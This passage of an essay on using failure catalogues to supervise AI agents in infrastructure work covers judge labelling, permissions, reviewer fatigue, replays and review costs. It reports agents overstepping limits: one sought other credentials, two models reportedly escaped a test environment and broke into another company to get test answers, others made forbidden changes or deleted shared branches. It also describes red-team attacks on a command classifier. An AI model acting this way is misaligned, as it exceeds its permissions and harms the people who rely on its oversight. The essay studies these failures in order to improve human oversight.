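|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, cloud incidents | 3 | 82.5 | 65.9 | 33.3 |
| Earlier datasets, mixed tasks | 10 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| τ-bench, online retail | 36 | 42.7 | 47.0 | 33.3 |
| Magentic-One, web and files | 33 | 36.4 | 46.2 | 34.1 |

The high score for steps on Flash is due in large part to its short runs, where even a random choice would often be right. Flash's category score is the most relevant to infrastructure, and about a third of those labels were wrong. The list of broken rules helped in most cases, but it could also be misleading. In one Flash run, the query failed because its server address was faulty, but the list contained many rule violations involving the query, which pointed towards the wrong category.

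Without the list, the judge got 30.8 percent of the τ-bench categories right, slightly less than if it had always guessed the most common one. That category, "under-specified user intent", covers cases where the agent lacked information it needed, and it accounts for a third of the τ-bench failures. In the tests that Barke and colleagues broke down by category, the judge didn't identify any failures of this kind, with or without the list, so a catalogue based on those labels would have missed the most common problem.

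The choice of judge also affects the labels. On Flash, the best category score was 65.9 percent with GPT-5, 55.6 percent with o3 and 41.3 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models assigned different detailed causes to the same failures under the same definitions, although these judges saw only the final answer and the correct answer. Newer models probably label better, but a team that changes its judge should relabel some old runs with the new one before comparing results across quarters.

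Models do better on simpler questions. Shah and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 only whether a report described a real fault. It found 97 percent of the real faults in one test, and in a later check of 68 reports it agreed with people on 85 percent. Engineers can use a filter like this to avoid a lot of reading and still decide for themselves what the catalogue will contain.

A sensible way to label the failures is to have a model propose a step and a category for every failed task, which costs about 18 cents a run with the *AGENTRX* method. People then label every serious incident and a random sample of the rest without seeing the model's answers. The team can use that sample to correct the model's totals, as in a pull request audit. The sample has to include runs from every category the model assigned, because the model will put failures it never recognises into other categories.

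## How to use a failure catalogue to supervise agents

A failure catalogue is worth maintaining only if it changes how people supervise agents. It can help them decide what an agent may do alone, what a reviewer must check, when the agent must stop and ask, and which past failures to replay when the model or harness changes.

### What an agent may do alone

For this decision, the catalogue's entries on consequences and detection matter more than its failure counts. Suppose the tea shop's agents have botched six rollbacks of the storefront and one deletion of a storage volume. Each bad rollback showed up on the error graph within minutes, and an engineer reversed it. The shop lost two days of orders because of the deletion. It can let agents roll back the storefront on their own and keep volume deletions for people, even though rollbacks go wrong more often.

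A short record without failures is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent has done a task n times without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Thirty rollbacks without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 10 percent, and engineers would need about 300 to rule out a rate above 1 percent. Google similarly lets an agent act without approval only after it has a statistically significant record of success, measured against answers that experts have verified, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues.

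Permission can also depend on the circumstances. Google gives the example of draining a group of servers, which means directing traffic away from them. This may be low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk when the region is busiest. The tea shop could let an agent restart the checkout on its own, except during a sale.

### What a reviewer must check

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) separates the code an agent produces from the actions it takes along the way, whose effects may never appear in the code. If an agent ran a command to open a firewall while testing, a reviewer who reads only the pull request will miss it. The reviewer also needs a list of the commands that changed something.

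The catalogue can supply the specific checks. Pull request 412, for example, is a reason to check whether the tea shop's Terraform plans delete or replace anything that holds data. Repairs to running systems need other checks, and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about which ones. The benchmark gave agents an hour to repair realistic applications on Kubernetes. It then kept traffic running for three minutes, restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked whether the agent had stayed within its permitted changes.

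The best combination of model and settings passed 64.3 percent of the time. Of the 1,948 failures, 782 were repairs that worked when the agent finished but did not last, and 448 involved a forbidden change. Together, these two groups make up 63 percent of the failures. A reviewer could catch many of them by restarting the service and measuring again, and by comparing the agent's changes with what the task required. Neither check requires understanding the whole repair. But the ten agents failed in different ways, and no single fix helped them all, so a team should choose its checks based on its own catalogue.

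### When the agent must stop and ask

The PocketOS accident began when an agent found that its credentials did not match and went looking for others. A catalogue entry for this failure leads to the rule that an agent should stop and ask if the credentials issued for its task don't work. The harness should enforce the rule by keeping other tokens out of the agent's reach.

Reviewers make worse decisions when they are asked to approve too many actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a program that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second can be less safe because the tired reviewer starts to approve actions without reading them.

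Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt during a coding session whose text had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

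The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so engineers guarding their own database would probably do better. The result also favours a product that Anthropic sells, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

It makes sense for agents to ask for approval only when they risk one of the catalogued failures that do serious damage, and to combine small steps into one plan. Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of individual permission prompts but 39 percent of plans. This doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because a plan contains more to disagree with. But a plan does give them enough context to object. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the robotics company Nuro built a filter in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

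### Which failures to replay

Datadog learned the value of replays after a seemingly harmless change made its investigating agent less reliable. According to Barton in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, the team began giving the agent the name of the affected service at the start of each case. This helped in a handful of tests, but it also pulled in irrelevant data that confused the agent in other cases. The team found out only when investigations across the company began to miss causes.

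Datadog now stores past incidents with their verified causes and a reconstruction of the evidence available at the time. It replays the full set every week and whenever a new model arrives. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the team learned within days which kinds of investigation had got worse.

Engineers also need to run replays after changing the harness, because the change can cause breakdowns between model and harness even when the model stays the same. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorted 1,100 failed coding runs into five types, one of which is this kind of breakdown. Examples include a tool request that gets no answer and a finished patch that the harness loses.

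The tea shop should replay every expensive failure, a few examples of each common one, and some tasks that went well, since a change can break those too. It also needs to repeat each replay. In the November overload, the old model ignored the database's extra traffic in seven of ten runs. If a new model does so in two of ten, the improvement could be chance, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 7 percent of the time. Another ten or twenty runs would cost little compared with wrongly letting the new model close incidents alone.

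### When a review pays for itself

Reviews take time, so a team should compare that time with what they save. If a share p of changes fail, a review catches a share c of the failures, each failure costs L engineer-hours and the review takes r hours, then

net saving per change = p × c × L − r

Suppose 2 percent of a class of changes fail, each failure wastes 40 hours, and a 15-minute review catches 60 percent of them. On average, the review saves 0.02 × 0.60 × 40 = 0.48 hours per change and takes 0.25 hours, for a net gain of 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes. If a failure wastes only one hour, the same review saves 0.012 hours, or 43 seconds, and isn't worth doing.

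The failure rate is rarely known this precisely. If the 2 percent comes from four failures in 200 changes, the Wilson interval runs from 0.8 to 5.0 percent. The table shows the net saving, in hours per change, across that range.

| Failure rate (%) | Failure costs 1 hour | Failure costs 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| 2.0 | −0.24 | +0.23 |
| 5.0 | −0.22 | +0.95 |

With 40-hour failures, the review breaks even at a failure rate of 0.25 / (0.60 × 40), or about 1 percent. That rate lies inside the interval, so the evidence doesn't show whether the review saves time overall. Keeping an unnecessary review wastes three or four minutes per change, while dropping a necessary one could waste 57 minutes, so the shop should keep the review and continue counting failures. With one-hour failures, the review loses time at every rate in the interval, so a better estimate of the rate would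 not change the decision.

The catch rate matters just as much. At a 2 percent failure rate and 40 hours per failure, a review must catch at least 31 percent of failures to save more time than it takes. A team can estimate its own catch rate by dividing the number of failures its reviewers caught by the number it knows about. The true rate is lower if some failures went unnoticed. If reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, each 15-minute review would save about 7 minutes on average. That comparison is pessimistic, because the testers were approving prompts, which takes only seconds.

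Averages can obscure the most serious failures. An average of 40 engineer-hours could come from nine failures that took one hour each and a tenth that took 391. A review that caught only the nine would have a 90 percent catch rate but save about one minute per change. Engineer-hours also leave out lost orders and customers, so a review can be worthwhile even if, by this formula, it takes more time than it saves.

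### Whether agents should be first on call

People disagree about how much an agent should do before involving a person. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that on-call work developed around a shortage of human attention. To avoid waking engineers unnecessarily, teams set alerts to fire only when trouble is obvious, and ignore early signs such as the slowest requests becoming 3 percent slower. Tane argues that agents can examine thousands of weak signals, dismiss false alarms with written reasons, and page a person only when they're stuck, with the evidence already assembled. Agents also write much of the code now, so if only people can work out what broke, their speed limits how fast the company can release changes.

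There is a strong case for letting agents investigate first, even setting aside Tane, who sells a product based on this idea. At Anthropic, Claude posts its first analysis of a pipeline failure a median of 14 minutes after the incident opens.

Tane suggests a two-week trial in which an agent with read-only access investigates the team's noisiest alert before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often an engineer concluded something the agent had not. The trial is easy to run and safe, but it favours the agent. An engineer who reads the agent's answer first may adopt it, and an agent that called everything a false alarm would do well on an alert that is nearly always false. The trial would be fairer if engineers wrote down their own conclusions before reading the agent's, and if it included alerts that have led to real incidents. It also doesn't test whether the agent can make repairs.

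In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will fix many incidents but replies that the danger lies in the repairs. A controller that can handle many situations has to be complex, which makes its behavior harder for people to predict. Agents may also pursue a goal in ways that no colleague would. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test.

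Hochstein fears an incident that begins with a problem too difficult for the agents. They try to repair it and make it worse. Engineers join late and have to deal with both the original fault and the effects of every failed repair, while the agents may still be changing the system. Better models might not help, because their behaviour could become more complex without becoming more like a person's. This is a prediction, and Hochstein cites no outage that followed the whole sequence. But parts of it happened in SREGym, where agents changed the wrong component before anyone had found the fault.

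Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google argue that trying to preserve manual repair skills is counterproductive once agents do the routine work. They say engineers should instead design the limits on agents, choose the cases that test them, and review designs and policies. Google aims to produce up to four times as much code as it does now, and people who try to read all of it line by line will end up approving it without thinking. A limit built into the infrastructure doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. For example, a tool can block any request to drain servers, whoever makes it, unless the other servers have room for the traffic.

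Such limits address much of Hochstein's worry, but permitted actions can still do harm in combination. If agents handle all the easy incidents, engineers will get only the hardest ones, with little recent practice. I would therefore not give up manual skills as readily as Google suggests. Engineers can also practice on the replays used to test a new model.

Tane and Hochstein disagree more about how much an agent may change before a person joins than about who should investigate first. If agents must submit every fix as a pull request for approval, they can't make matters worse on their own, but somebody has to be awake to approve it. A reasonable compromise is to page a person as soon as the first repair fails, and to make the agent undo that repair before trying another. The only drawback of paging early is that it interrupts someone. Banning second attempts would lose some good repairs,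 since undoing a failed repair and retrying seems to have helped Stratus in SREGym.

### When nobody in a team of agents checks the whole system

Some failures call for reorganising the agents rather than tightening their permissions. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied one in which agents that behave responsibly alone become less careful in a team. In their main test, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating even 27 of the 100 test patients would bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending.

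In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second test, on recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. How a model behaves on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

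Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did discover it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. They tried several remedies, and the table compares each with the ordinary team across all the models. The last column estimates how much of the gain came from more testing, discovery and fixing.

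| Set-up | Gain in sepsis cases caught (points) | Explained by testing, discovery and fixing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making every agent more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems.

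The explanation is plausible but not certain. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew how each run had turned out, which could have made the link between behaviour and outcome look stronger than it is. In the news test, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, and a Claude Opus 4.6 team with both remedies still scored 8 points below the single agent. The study also covers only Claude models, and in both tests a better safety score came with a worse result on the business goal.

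A similar problem can arise in infrastructure work. At the tea shop, one agent might edit the Terraform files, another the Kubernetes manifests and a third the alerts. Each could finish its part correctly without any of them placing a test order. The team could fix this by assigning one agent to test the complete checkout and letting it change any of the three parts, subject to the usual approvals.

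### Teams that have changed their rules

Anthropic is one of the few companies that have explained how studying agent failures changed their permissions or reviews. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses cases from Anthropic's internal log of overeager agents to show which actions the mode's automatic check should block. In one case, an agent deleted shared code branches after a vague request. On Anthropic's pipeline team, Claude adds each resolved incident to a file that it reads before the next investigation, and engineers move recurring lessons into Claude's standing instructions.

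Amazon's changes are harder to interpret. The Stack points out that the peer-review rule Amazon introduced after the Kiro interruption does not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The only change Amazon confirms making after the March outages is an update to its internal guidance. Amazon gives no figures on whether either change reduced failures.

### Objections to relying on a catalogue

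A failure catalogue needs updating as models change. ITBench-AA scores rose during 2026, which suggests that old failure rates go out of date quickly. The kinds of failure change too. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before it had observed the state of the system it was working on. Gemini 3.7 usually observed the state but failed later, so a fix for the older model's problem might do little for the newer one.

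*ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness, and found specific errors that persisted when either one changed. In one, the agent kept planning a necessary call but never made it before the run ended. Replays can show which catalogue entries still apply. If many no longer do, a team can build new categories from recent trajectories, as *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) does automatically. Limits based on consequences last longer, because deleting a volume does the same damage whichever model does it.

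A catalogue also contains only the failures that somebody noticed. The best remedy is to recheck a random sample of apparent successes. If the tea shop rereads 40 of 280 and finds two wrong, it can estimate that about 14 of the 280 are wrong. This estimate is rough, with an interval of 4 to 46, but it is much better than assuming zero. Google also has experts examine a varied sample of incidents to correct its automatic labels. Sampling cannot reveal a failure that left no trace in the records.

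Engineers may also tune an agent to the catalogue until it handles the listed cases and little else. Datadog found that its early replays were too easy because they included only evidence related to the fault. Adding unrelated services and errors cut the pass rate by roughly 11 percent, but made the results a better indication of how the agent would perform in production.

A team can test for this problem directly by hiding some cases from its engineers. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's command classifier and shared some of the successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that learning from known failures can help with new ones, at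 least if they are similar. The tea shop could likewise hide a fifth of its past incidents from whoever writes the agent's instructions.

The last objection is that a reviewer who has ticked off every failure in the catalogue may feel that the change is safe and stop looking for others. There is evidence that reviewers relax with experience, although it does not involve catalogues. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. The approval rate for people's pull requests in the same projects did not rise over the period.

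Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than improved code does, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly.

They recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect some changes after a long run of approvals. A team can also test its reviewers the way Anthropic tested its paid participants. Every few weeks, someone could add an old failure, such as the plan that replaces the orders database, to the review queue of a repository that can't deploy anything, and record whether the reviewer stops it.
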